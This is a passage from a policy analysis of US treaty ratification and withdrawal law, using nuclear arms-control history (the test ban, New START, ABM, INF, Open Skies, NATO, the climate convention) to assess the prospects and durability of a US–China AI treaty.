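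This is some of the best evidence that an American policy of restraint can last without the Senate's consent. But the United States gave up little by not testing. It had already carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests, more than any other country, and had the laboratories to make use of the results. A new round of testing around the world would have helped its rivals catch up. Stopping AI development would be a bigger sacrifice for the leading country, unless its leaders believed that more advanced systems would endanger it as well.

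The treaty has never come into force, because it requires ratification by a list of countries that includes the United States and China. Even so, under the international law of treaties, a country that has signed a treaty should not act against its purpose unless it has made clear that it will not ratify. Spring wanted Obama to announce that the United States would not ratify, which would have ended the obligation, but Obama did not. An American signature on an AI treaty could offer China similarly weak protection while the Senate deliberated.

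Russia ratified the test ban in 2000 and revoked its ratification in November 2023. Its leaders said that this matched the American position and that Russia would not test unless the United States did first.

On 30 October 2025 Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. A few days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, whose department runs the weapons laboratories, said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Vladimir Putin still ordered officials to draw up proposals for possible Russian tests. In February 2026 the State Department accused China of secretly conducting a small explosive test in June 2020, which China denied. Opponents of the treaty had predicted in 1999 that small tests would lead to this kind of dispute. Because the treaty is not in force, no country can demand an on-site inspection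 to settle it.

The episode also shows the effect of not ratifying the treaty. Had it been in force, Trump would have had to give six months' notice of withdrawal before any explosive test. Because it was not, he could unsettle a 33-year-old policy with a social media post.

### The price of New START

Eleven years after the test-ban vote, supporters of arms control won Senate approval of New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each for ten years. Obama signed the treaty in April 2010, and the Senate voted 71 to 26 for it on 22 December. With 97 senators voting, it needed 65 votes. All 58 members of the Democratic caucus voted for it, along with 13 of the 42 Republicans.

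Obama made concessions to win those votes. After long bargaining with Kyl, his administration raised its spending plans for the nuclear weapons complex to about $85 billion over ten years. Obama also wrote to Senate leaders promising to go ahead with missile defences in Europe. Kyl still voted against the treaty. Democrats had lost six seats in the November elections, so supporters wanted to finish before the new senators arrived. They used the 60-vote procedure to end the debate, and Spring complained that they had "rammed the treaty through".

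Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) use the term "ratification premium" for what a president concedes to win senators' support for a treaty. They argue that a president with a dovish reputation has to offer hawkish senators more than a hawkish president would. When a hawk recommends an arms treaty, doubters can assume that he has already looked after the country's defences. They trust a dove less, so they ask for something tangible, such as money for weapons.

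The Senate's votes on the main arms control treaties since 1963 fit that argument. The table lists the president in office at the time of each vote.

| Treaty | Year of vote | President | Votes for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | Kennedy (Democrat) | 80–19 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1969 | Nixon (Republican) | 83–15 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972 | Nixon (Republican) | 88–2 |
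| INF Treaty | 1988 | Reagan (Republican) | 93–5 |
| START I | 1992 | George H. W. Bush (Republican) | 93–6 |
| START II | 1996 | Clinton (Democrat) | 87–4 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997 | Clinton (Democrat) | 74–26 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban | 1999 | Clinton (Democrat) | 48–51 |
| Moscow Treaty | 2003 | George W. Bush (Republican) | 95–0 |
| New START | 2010 | Obama (Democrat) | 71–26 |

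On average, about six senators voted against a treaty under a Republican president and about 25 under a Democrat. These averages come from only ten votes, on treaties that differed a great deal. The Moscow Treaty, which nobody opposed, had no inspections of its own and required little. A Republican president had negotiated START II, the most popular of the treaties approved under a Democrat. The averages also leave out treaties that presidents chose not to put to a vote. In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to delay considering SALT II, and the Senate never voted on it.

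The gap may also come from how each party's senators vote and have little to do with a president's reputation. Democratic senators have tended to vote for arms control whoever proposed it, while many Republicans have needed a Republican president to persuade them. Either way, an AI treaty would be much easier to pass if a Republican president submitted it.

Money for the nuclear weapons complex made it easier for the United States to live within New START, but it also left the country better prepared for the treaty's end. The equivalent for AI might be subsidies for chip factories, or a government reserve of data centres kept ready in case China cheats. That would reassure senators, but China would see it as preparation for leaving the AI treaty.

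### What Democrats have asked for

On 23 September 2026, shortly before Xi Jinping was due to meet Trump in Washington, 17 Democratic senators urged Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with China on the most advanced AI. In a letter quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, they asked for standards on testing, human control of autonomous systems and technical means of verifying that both sides comply. They also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). Chris Van Hollen of Maryland led the effort, and the signers included Elizabeth Warren and Tammy Duckworth.

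The signers made up a little over a third of the 47 senators who then caucused with the Democrats. They supported negotiations but did not commit to any particular treaty. Some of their colleagues probably agreed without signing.

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, has gone much further. He was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. He and Greg Casar, a Democratic House member from Texas, published their bill on the same day as the senators' letter. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Violators could face up to 20 years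 in prison. The bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

The bill resembles the law that a treaty would need before it could bind American companies, but its definition of superintelligence is very broad. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, applies the term to any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model that its president, Greg Brockman, said might qualify as artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level AI. Companies could reasonably ask whether the ban would cover products they already sell.

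The Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) gave the bill "long odds" in a Congress that Republicans then controlled. Casar acknowledged in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) that some critics also opposed a compulsory pause at home without an international agreement. That objection helps the case for a treaty, because it would disappear if China stopped too.

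Support for slowing down has since spread beyond the party's left. On 7 December Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, which Trump carried in 2024, called for an immediate pause on advanced AI development and data centre construction (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). She also wanted to stop selling chips to China. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, had pressed Trump in September to restrict China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment. Democrats can want both a deal and tighter controls, but China may expect relief from those controls in exchange for accepting limits on AI.

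### Where Republicans stand

Trump has dismissed the dangers of AI as a "hoax". In a speech at the United Nations in September 2026, he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins and that the United States would stay ahead of China. Yet his administration had planned talks with China on AI guardrails after his visit to Beijing in May. Semafor found that opinion on those talks did not divide neatly by party, and that even people who saw value in them were wary of trusting China.

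Other Republicans were more worried than the president. More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (Raw Story, 2026). John Thune, then the Senate majority leader, wanted a "light touch" but thought guardrails for the most advanced models made sense. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reported that he was working with Ted Cruz, a fellow Republican, to reintroduce a bill Thune had written with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, which would make companies guard against catastrophic risks and accept federal oversight. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was pressing for a vote on another bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender,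 2026).

These proposals would regulate companies at home, and a senator could support all of them while opposing any deal with China. Thune described the two countries as being in a race. Even modest measures divided Republicans. In September John Kennedy of Louisiana asked the Senate to fast-track a bill requiring an emergency off-switch in advanced models. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, also a Republican, blocked it by objecting. Paul wanted a committee to study the problem first.

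Distrust of China is also one of the few things the parties agree on. In May 2026 the Democrat Chris Coons and the Republican Pete Ricketts led 16 senators in a resolution on China's threat to American security and prosperity (Office of Sen. Chris Coons, *Senator Coons leads bipartisan group of senators highlighting Chinese threat*, 2026). An AI treaty would need the votes of many senators who think this way. The Senate approved the Cold War treaties despite similar distrust of the Soviet Union, but the inspections had to satisfy the doubters.

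### Counting votes in the new Senate

According to Thomas (2026), in *Mary Peltola projected to flip Alaska Senate seat, giving Democrats 56-44 majority*, the Senate that meets in January 2027 will have 56 members on the Democratic side, including two independents, and 44 Republicans. If all 100 senators vote, a treaty needs 67 votes. With the whole Democratic side in favour, it needs 11 of the 44 Republicans. If six Democrats defect, it needs 17.

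Past treaties give a rough idea of whether 11 Republican votes are realistic. The next table takes the share of Republicans who supported each of three treaties voted on under Democratic presidents and applies it to the 44 Republicans in the new Senate, assuming all 56 Democrats vote yes.

| Earlier treaty | Republicans in favour | Same share of 44 | Total votes for an AI treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
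| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1999 | 4 of 54 | 3 | 59 |
| New START, 2010 | 13 of 42 | 14 | 70 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | 29 of 55 | 23 | 79 |

An AI treaty could therefore pass with slightly less Republican support than New START received. But New START was a familiar kind of agreement, with a fixed term and a system of inspections that both countries had used before. A permanent ban on superintelligence would be more like the test ban, which was new, permanent and hard to verify. It would also cost private companies far more than either treaty did. Given the positions senators had taken by late 2026, a permanent ban would probably fall well short of 67 votes, while a limited pause with strong inspections might come closer.

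Elections give Republican senators little reason to support the treaty. Only three of their seats are in states that Trump won by less than ten points in 2024 (Kondik 2026, *The New Shape of the Senate*), so at least eight of the 11 Republicans needed would have to come from states he won comfortably. Many of those senators have more to fear from a challenger in their own party than from a Democrat. Democrats will hold 18 seats in states that Trump won. They could lose some of them in 2028, and each seat lost to an opponent of the treaty would raise the number of Republicans needed by one.

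The new majority will control the committee and the calendar, so no Republican chair could do what Helms did. But the Senate cannot vote on a treaty that the president has not sent, and Trump's term runs until January 2029. The best chance of reaching 67 votes before then is for Trump, the politician who has argued most loudly against limits, to change his mind and negotiate one himself. If all 44 Republicans followed him, he would need only 23 Democrats, and 17 have already asked him in writing to negotiate.

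Senate approval can also be slow. New START took more than eight months from signature to vote, even with a president pushing hard for it, and the test ban took three years. If a one-year pause had to wait for the Senate, most of the year could pass before it took effect. For a short pause, an ordinary act of Congress would be easier to pass. It would normally need 60 Senate votes to end debate, including four Republicans if the Democrats stay united, plus a House majority and the president's signature.

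## Who can take the United States out of a treaty

Even if an AI treaty won 67 votes, a later president could probably withdraw from it without anyone's approval. The Constitution sets out how the United States enters a treaty but contains no rule for leaving one. David Koplow, a Georgetown law professor who had worked on arms control in government, called this omission odd in *U.S. Withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty*, a guest post that Krepon (2020) introduced.

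International law is clearer than American law on this question. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026), a head of state can take a country out of a treaty if the treaty permits withdrawal and the country follows the treaty's procedure. China would normally accept an American president's formal notice as valid, even if lawyers in Washington doubted the president's right to send it. The dispute within the United States is over whose approval the president needs first.

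### How the power moved from Congress to the president

The United States first ended treaties in July 1798, when it was close to war with France. Congress passed a law declaring that four treaties with France no longer bound the country, and President John Adams signed it. Thomas Jefferson concluded that only an act of the legislature could end a treaty. Many later lawyers have treated the 1798 law as an oddity, because Congress has never again tried to end a treaty without having the president notify the other government.

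For most of the 19th century, Congress and the president shared the decision to leave a treaty. Congress would authorise or instruct the president to give notice, and the president usually complied. In 1846, after Congress passed a resolution on ending an agreement with Britain over the Oregon Territory, Secretary of State James Buchanan told the American envoy in London that he and the president had a duty to conform to it. At other times the president gave notice and Congress approved afterwards.

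William McKinley broke with earlier practice in 1899 by ending parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland on his own. A 1909 State Department memorandum still called joint action with Congress the more "effective and unquestionable" method. Calvin Coolidge did the same as McKinley in 1927 with a convention with Mexico on smuggling, and acting alone became routine under Franklin Roosevelt.

*Treaty Termination and Historical Gloss* (Bradley 2014) attributes the rise of unilateral presidential withdrawal to a long accumulation of executive claims that Congress did little to resist. Bradley's later summary of his research, *New Book on Historical Gloss and Foreign Affairs, Part III* (The Volokh Conspiracy), adds that the country was playing a larger role in the world and signing more treaties, more of which had exit clauses. Lawyers use "historical gloss" to mean letting long practice settle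 what the constitutional text leaves open. On that basis, Bradley and most other specialists accept that a president may withdraw from a treaty unilaterally if the treaty allows it and Congress has not forbidden it. Trump withdrew from five Senate-approved treaties in his first term, and Biden ended a tax treaty with Hungary.

The precedents for a president withdrawing from a treaty alone may be weaker than they look. Brookings' *Envisioning the Legal Fight over NATO Withdrawal* summarises a July 2026 meeting of congressional staff and legal experts. One participant had examined a State Department list of such withdrawals that government lawyers often cite. Most involved old naturalisation treaties that Supreme Court rulings had made unenforceable, and the executive had consulted the Senate Foreign Relations Committee before ending them. Because nobody opposed these exits, they are poor evidence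 of what a president may do when Congress objects.

### Two lawsuits without an answer

In December 1978 Jimmy Carter announced that he would recognise the People's Republic of China and end the 1954 defence treaty with Taiwan. Congress had recently asked, in a non-binding provision, to be consulted before any such change. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. A trial judge ruled that Carter needed the approval of Congress or the Senate, but an appeals court ruled that he did not. On 13 December 1979, without hearing oral argument, the U.S. Supreme Court set aside the appeals court's decision and ordered the trial court to dismiss the case. *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) has no majority opinion.

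| Justices | Position |
|---|---|
| Rehnquist, Burger, Stewart, Stevens | Dismiss: the elected branches must settle this "political question" |
| Powell | Dismiss: too early, because Congress had not formally opposed Carter |
| Marshall | Dismiss, without giving reasons |
| White, Blackmun | Hear full argument before deciding |
| Brennan | Rule for Carter, because presidents alone recognise foreign governments |

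In Goldwater v. Carter (1979), only four of the nine justices called the dispute over Carter's ending of the defence treaty with Taiwan a political question, and only Brennan decided whether Carter had acted lawfully. Brennan relied on the president's power to recognise foreign governments, which would not help a president who wanted to leave an AI treaty. Powell wrote that if Congress had formally challenged the president's authority, "it would be the duty of this Court to resolve the issue".

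Carter's withdrawal from the mutual defense treaty with Taiwan stood, and presidents have ended dozens of treaties on their own since then. Beijing had wanted the United States to leave the Taiwan treaty. Congress responded to the withdrawal by passing the Taiwan Relations Act, which kept American arms available to the island by law.

In 2002, 32 members of the House sued George W. Bush for withdrawing from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without asking Congress. They argued in *Kucinich v. Bush* that a president can no more end a treaty than repeal a statute, because the Constitution makes both the supreme law of the land. Judge John Bates dismissed the case on 30 December, six months after the withdrawal took effect. According to the Arms Control Association, he found that the members had suffered no personal injury and that the question was political as long as Congress had not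 asserted itself. The members did not appeal.

Powell and Bates both left open the possibility that a court would rule if Congress as a body objected. Congress did not formally object until 2023, although it tried to slow a withdrawal in 2019.

### The notice rule for Open Skies

The Open Skies Treaty let its 34 members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. When the Trump administration considered leaving, the House proposed barring the use of defence funds for a withdrawal unless the government met certain conditions. The final law, passed in December 2019, only required the secretaries of state and defence to notify four congressional committees at least 120 days before giving notice to the other treaty members. Trump signed the law but said he would follow this requirement only where it was consistent with his "exclusive constitutional authorities".

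On 22 May 2020 the Trump administration notified both Congress and the members of the Open Skies Treaty that it would withdraw. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch treats as binding on itself, had advised that Congress could not make the president wait. *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020), dated 22 September, gives the office's reasons. The withdrawal became final on 22 November, but the public did not see the opinion until December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *OLC*.

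If Trump had waited the 120 days, he could not have given notice until 19 September, and the treaty's six-month notice period would have run until March 2021. Biden could then have cancelled the withdrawal before it took effect. Instead, the withdrawal was already complete when he took office in January, and he did not rejoin the treaty. Some members of Congress protested, but Congress took no formal action.

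### The NATO statute

In December 2023 Congress passed a law forbidding the president to "suspend, terminate, denounce, or withdraw" from the North Atlantic Treaty without either the consent of two-thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress. The law also bars spending on an unauthorised withdrawal and requires 180 days' notice to the relevant congressional committees. It was the first American statute to prohibit a president from unilaterally withdrawing from a treaty.

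Its lead sponsors were Tim Kaine, a Democrat, and Marco Rubio, then a Republican senator and now Trump's secretary of state and national security adviser. After NATO allies declined to help reopen the Strait of Hormuz during the war with Iran, Rubio said that Washington would have to re-examine its relations with the alliance (Al-Monitor, 2026). Trump said he was "absolutely" considering leaving, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?* (2026), but he did not announce a withdrawal in his televised address that night. In September a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced another bill, under which any withdrawal would lapse after 30 days unless Congress approved it (Raufoglu, *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push ‘NATO Shield’ Bill*, 2026).

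### Whether Congress can restrict a withdrawal

A court would probably start from an opinion that Justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1952, when the Supreme Court stopped Harry Truman from seizing the country's steel mills. Jackson reasoned that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has taken no position, and weakest when Congress has forbidden it, in which case the president wins only if the power belongs to the presidency alone. Most treaty withdrawals have fallen into the uncertain category. Leaving NATO would now fall into the weakest, so a court would have to decide whether the power to withdraw belongs to the president alone.

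The Office of Legal Counsel argues that the president alone has the power to use a treaty's exit clause. Its reasoning is that only the president speaks for the country to foreign governments, and only the president can ratify a treaty after the Senate consents. The office relies heavily on *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law on how passports should describe Jerusalem. The justices held that presidents alone recognise foreign states, partly because the nation must "speak with one voice". Defenders of presidential power also point out that presidents can dismiss, without the Senate's consent, many officials whom it had to approve.

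Critics reply that *Zivotofsky* was a narrow decision about recognition, and that in the same case the Court said Congress keeps substantial powers over foreign affairs. Those powers include regulating foreign commerce, which an AI treaty would affect heavily, and passing laws to carry treaties out. Congress has also ordered withdrawals. In 1986 it told the government to end agreements with South Africa, and the Reagan administration complied with the order on air services despite its constitutional objections. If Congress can order the president to leave a treaty, it seems strange that Congress cannot order the president to stay. Hessel, in a Yale Law Journal note, adds that in the founding period leaving a treaty could justify a war, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to start one.

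The critics seem to have the better case. The Congressional Research Service found no executive branch claim of exclusive power before 2020. Until then, presidents had claimed only that they could act alone when Congress had not restricted them. Bradley accepts that narrower power, but thinks Congress can limit withdrawal by statute and the Senate can limit it through conditions attached to its consent. Jack Goldsmith, who used to work in the Office of Legal Counsel, doubts that the Supreme Court would adopt the office's view. But in Executive Functions' *Can Trump Defy Congress and Pull Out of the North Atlantic Treaty?* he predicts that Trump would probably succeed in leaving NATO, because the courts might never decide the case.

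### Who could sue

The political-question doctrine is a smaller obstacle than it was in 1979. In a 2012 ruling earlier in the passport dispute, the Supreme Court held that deciding whether a statute is constitutional is ordinary work for judges, even when the statute concerns foreign policy. A challenge under the NATO law would require them to make that kind of decision. According to *The potential US withdrawal from NATO under American law*, an analysis from the Polish research institute PISM, there is a substantial possibility that American courts would rule on the merits.

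Standing is the harder requirement. A plaintiff must show a concrete injury of their own that a court can remedy, and individual members of Congress generally cannot sue over a loss of power that all members share. A whole chamber has a better chance if it authorises the suit. An early version of the NATO law would have authorised a suit in advance, but negotiators dropped that provision from the final text, as Scott Anderson explained in Lawfare. Washington Monthly (2026) judged that the Republican-controlled Congress would never vote to sue. The Senate that meets in January 2027 may be more willing, since Thomas reported a projected Democratic majority of 56 to 44. Supporters might still need 60 votes to end debate on a resolution to sue.

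Participants at the Brookings meeting also discussed whether 34 senators could sue to stop a withdrawal. The argument is that because 34 votes can keep the country out of a treaty, 34 senators should be able to keep it in, and a president who withdraws unilaterally has nullified their votes. Defenders of the NATO statute would have difficulty using this theory, because the statute lets ordinary majorities in both houses approve a withdrawal even if 34 senators object. If an AI treaty had just won 67 votes, many senators would be willing to bring such a suit, but no court has accepted the argument.

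Private plaintiffs are scarce too. Fewer than 100 Americans may work directly for NATO in jobs that depend on American membership. The state of Virginia might sue over contracts that a university and the city of Norfolk hold with a NATO command. Large defence contractors have clearer losses but little wish to fight the administration in court. The companies most affected by an AI treaty would often gain from a withdrawal, so the most likely plaintiffs might be staff of an inspection body or firms that sold it monitoring equipment.

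Timing would further limit court challenges to a withdrawal. A suit filed before the president gives notice may be too early, and one filed after the withdrawal takes effect may be too late. Under NATO's rules, that leaves about a year to sue. An AI treaty with a three-month notice period would leave very little time to reach the Supreme Court.

### The exit from the climate convention

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the government to leave 66 international bodies and agreements. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), invoked his authority under the Constitution and American law in general terms. The list included the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the treaty under which countries later negotiated the Paris Agreement. The Senate had approved the convention in 1992 by voice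 vote, with no opposition, and Trump had kept the United States in it throughout his first term.

At first it was not entirely clear whether Trump meant to withdraw formally from the UNFCCC, because his order defined withdrawal from UN bodies as ending participation or funding, as Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* noted. The United States then gave formal notice on 27 February 2026 and will leave on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7 (Depositary Notification)* (2026).

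Neither the Senate's 1992 resolution nor any later statute restricted withdrawal from the convention, so on the mainstream view Trump acted lawfully. Harold Koh, a Yale law professor and former State Department legal adviser, disagrees. In a 2018 essay cited by *Withdrawing from the UN Climate Negotiations* (2026), he argued that presidents have no general power to leave international agreements unilaterally. In *Trump erased the Senate’s 1992 vote on a climate treaty*, he told E&E News that lawmakers could sue on the ground that Trump was nullifying a vote of Congress. *Kucinich* suggests that a suit by a few individual members would fail.

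### Whether a later president could rejoin

A country must belong to the UN climate convention to belong to the Paris Agreement. If rejoining the convention required a new Senate vote, Trump's order to leave it would also prevent a future president from rejoining the Paris Agreement without the Senate, as Biden did in 2021.

Sue Biniaz and Jean Galbraith argue in Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal* that the United States could rejoin the UN climate convention without a new Senate vote. In their view, the Senate's 1992 consent authorised presidents to join, and it remains in effect after a withdrawal unless the Senate repeals it. If a new president deposited the papers, the United States would become a party to the convention 90 days later and could rejoin the Paris Agreement 30 days after that.

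The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigned against the Paris Agreement, takes the opposite view in *Trump withdraws from UN Framework Convention*. It thinks a president would need the Senate's consent again to rejoin and would struggle to get it. No court has ruled on this either. Michael Gerrard observed that if judges call leaving a political question, they might say the same about rejoining, according to Inside Climate News' *As the Trump Administration Withdraws From Climate Treaties, Legal Scholars Debate*. In that case, a president who rejoined without the Senate's consent would probably succeed.

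Some experts at the Brookings meeting preferred to argue that an unlawful withdrawal never took effect. The World Health Organization similarly maintains that the United States has not validly left, because American law made paying its dues a condition of leaving.

An agreement between only the United States and China would be harder to restore than US membership in the climate convention, which will continue without the United States. A two-party treaty ends when one side leaves. Even if the Senate's earlier consent survived, a later president would need China to agree to the limits again, and China might by then have restarted its own programme.

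### What this means for an AI treaty

Under current practice, a president could withdraw the United States from an AI treaty without Congress's approval, even though joining it would have required the votes of 67 senators if all 100 voted. The Senate could not prevent the withdrawal by itself, even if every senator still supported the treaty. Congress could pass a law restricting withdrawal, as it did for NATO, but overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each house, and the Office of Legal Counsel would probably advise the president to ignore the law.

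Whether a president can withdraw alone matters much less for a short pause than for a permanent ban. If a one-year pause required a year's notice, as the NATO treaty and the climate convention do, a president who gave notice on the first day could leave only as the pause ended. A permanent ban would last only if every future president chose not to leave.

Leaving the treaty would not repeal the American law that implemented it, so a cap on training runs could still bind American companies after the president withdrew. But Congress can make such a law depend on the agreement, as it has with some trade deals, and it would have a strong reason to do so here, since few members would want American companies under a cap that no longer applied to Chinese ones. Even if the law survived, the president who withdrew from the treaty would be in charge of enforcing it.

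A president could also stop carrying out the treaty without leaving it. In 2025, while still a party to the climate convention, the United States skipped key meetings and failed to submit a mandatory emissions report. A participant at the Brookings meeting said that European governments now worry less about a formal American exit from NATO than about a president who blocks its decisions from inside. Under an AI treaty, a president could withhold money from the inspectors or decline to prosecute companies that exceeded the cap. Unlike a withdrawal with proper notice, this would break the treaty, and it would give China no warning period in which to prepare.

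## How the Anti-Ballistic Missile and INF treaties ended

Presidents have twice ended a permanent arms treaty with Moscow by withdrawing from it. George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2002, and Donald Trump left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2019. Formally, the two cases look almost the same. The main difference is that Russia was secretly breaking the INF Treaty, while Bush did not accuse Russia of breaking the ABM Treaty.

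| | ABM Treaty | INF Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| What it limited | Defences against long-range missiles: two sites with 100 interceptors each, cut to one site in 1974 | Banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km |
| Senate vote | 88–2 (August 1972) | 93–5 (May 1988) |
| Stated duration | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Exit clause | Six months' notice, if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised a party's supreme interests | The same |
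| In force | October 1972 to June 2002 (29 years 8 months) | June 1988 to August 2019 (31 years 2 months) |
| American notice | 13 December 2001 | 2 February 2019 |
| Main reasons given | Missile threats from terrorists and hostile smaller states | Russia's 9M729 missile; Trump also cited China |
| First American step afterwards | Began building interceptor silos in Alaska two days later | Tested a ground-launched cruise missile 16 days later |

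### Why the United States gave up missile defence

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) rested on the idea that missile defenses cause arms races, because if one country could shoot down most incoming missiles, the other would build more to get through. Each side therefore promised not to defend its whole territory against missiles. The treaty also banned the development and testing of interceptors based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. Each country checked the other's compliance by satellite, which was practical because the radars and launch sites were large.

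Only two senators voted against the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. They called it "immoral" to give up a means of defending Americans from nuclear attack, according to *SMDC History*, an article by an Army historian (Lang, 2017). The United States lost little by accepting the limit at the time, because nobody knew how to build a reliable missile defense. The Army opened its one permitted site, in North Dakota, in 1975 and shut it down within months.

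Ronald Reagan strained the ABM treaty in 1983 by proposing the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for missile defences partly based in space. In 1985 his officials argued that the treaty allowed tests of space weapons based on new technology, although earlier administrations had explained it differently to the Senate. Congress refused to pay for such tests. The Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, although the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders. The United States protested for years without leaving the treaty, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar.

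The treaty's limit on missile defence had lost most of its support in Congress before Bush was elected. North Korea had tested a long-range rocket, and in March 1999 senators voted 97 to 3 for a bill making it American policy to deploy a national missile defence as soon as the technology allowed. Bill Clinton tried and failed to persuade Russia to amend the treaty, and in September 2000 he left the decision on deployment to his successor. Bush was much readier than Clinton to withdraw from the treaty, and had said during his campaign that he would do so if Russia refused to change it.

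### Bush's notice

Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty less than eleven months after taking office. The exit clause required him to name the extraordinary events behind the decision. In the note to Moscow, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, American officials cited the spread of weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles among hostile states and other groups. They added that some of these had recently shown their willingness to attack the United States, a reference to the 11 September attacks, in which terrorists used hijacked airliners.

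According to Boese's *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty*, Joe Biden, then a senator from Delaware, doubted that the threats Bush cited met the treaty's standard for withdrawal. But Biden conceded that winning the argument would probably not stop the president. He and Carl Levin, another Democratic senator, also argued that the treaty was not yet blocking any test the Pentagon needed. Vladimir Putin told the *Financial Times* that neither terrorists nor rogue states had strategic missiles or were ever likely to have them. He was wrong about rogue states, and the danger Bush had identified became real 15 years later, when North Korea tested its first intercontinental missile in July 2017.

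Washington and Moscow disagree about how hard the United States tried to save the ABM treaty. Putin said Russia had been ready to modify it but that the Americans would discuss only how to leave it together. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, said the United States had made several proposals, but he acknowledged spending "the better part of the year" looking for a joint exit.

### Russia's first response

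In his statement on the day of the notice (2001), Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but accepted that the treaty allowed it. He said "with full certainty" that the withdrawal did not threaten Russia's security, because Russia had long been able to penetrate missile defences. The White House welcomed his statement in its *Response to Russian Statement on U.S. ABM Treaty Withdrawal* (2001).

Russian officials had warned earlier in 2001 that a unilateral exit could cause the collapse of more than 30 other security agreements, but this did not happen. *U.S. Withdraws From ABM Treaty; Global Response Muted* (Boese, 2002) reported that when the withdrawal took effect in June 2002, Russian defence minister Sergei Ivanov called the American defences "virtual" and said they required no immediate response. Putin wanted closer relations with the West at the time, so he had a reason to play down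 the damage. Ivanov had been blunter in December 2001, when he asked why other countries should abide by agreements if one country did not.

On 14 June 2002, the day after the ABM Treaty expired, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have cut each side to 3,500 deployed long-range warheads. START II had never come into force. The Russian parliament had ratified it in 2000 on the condition that the United States approve a package of related agreements, including some that clarified the ABM Treaty, and the United States never did. Boese (2002), in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*, judged the announcement more symbolic than substantive.

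The loss of START II still mattered in one way, because the treaty would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. President George H. W. Bush had called these the most destabilising strategic weapons, since a few of them can destroy many of the other side's missiles in a first strike. Without the treaty, Russia could keep the ones it had and build more.

Bush and Putin had already signed a replacement, the Moscow Treaty, on 24 May 2002. It committed each country to reduce its deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012, but it left out the ban on multiple warheads. In an article reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II, June 13/14* (2002), Paul Wolfowitz, Rumsfeld's deputy, wrote that he had "full confidence" the exit would not start an arms race with Russia. For about a decade events seemed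 to support him, as the two countries went on cutting their arsenals and agreed on New START in 2010.

### Did the withdrawal cause Russia's new weapons?

In March 2018 Putin gave a very different account, presenting a group of new nuclear weapons as Russia's answer to the American exit from the ABM Treaty, according to TASS's *Russia makes rapid headway in making new strategic weapons*. They included Avangard, a manoeuvrable glider that a missile releases at very high speed, and Sarmat, a heavy missile with multiple warheads. Two others, the Burevestnik cruise missile and the Poseidon underwater drone, use small nuclear reactors to travel almost any distance. Putin repeated the argument after a Sarmat test in May 2026, saying that Russia had been "forced" to protect its security, according to the Associated Press' *Putin hails Russia's test launch of a new ballistic missile* (2026).

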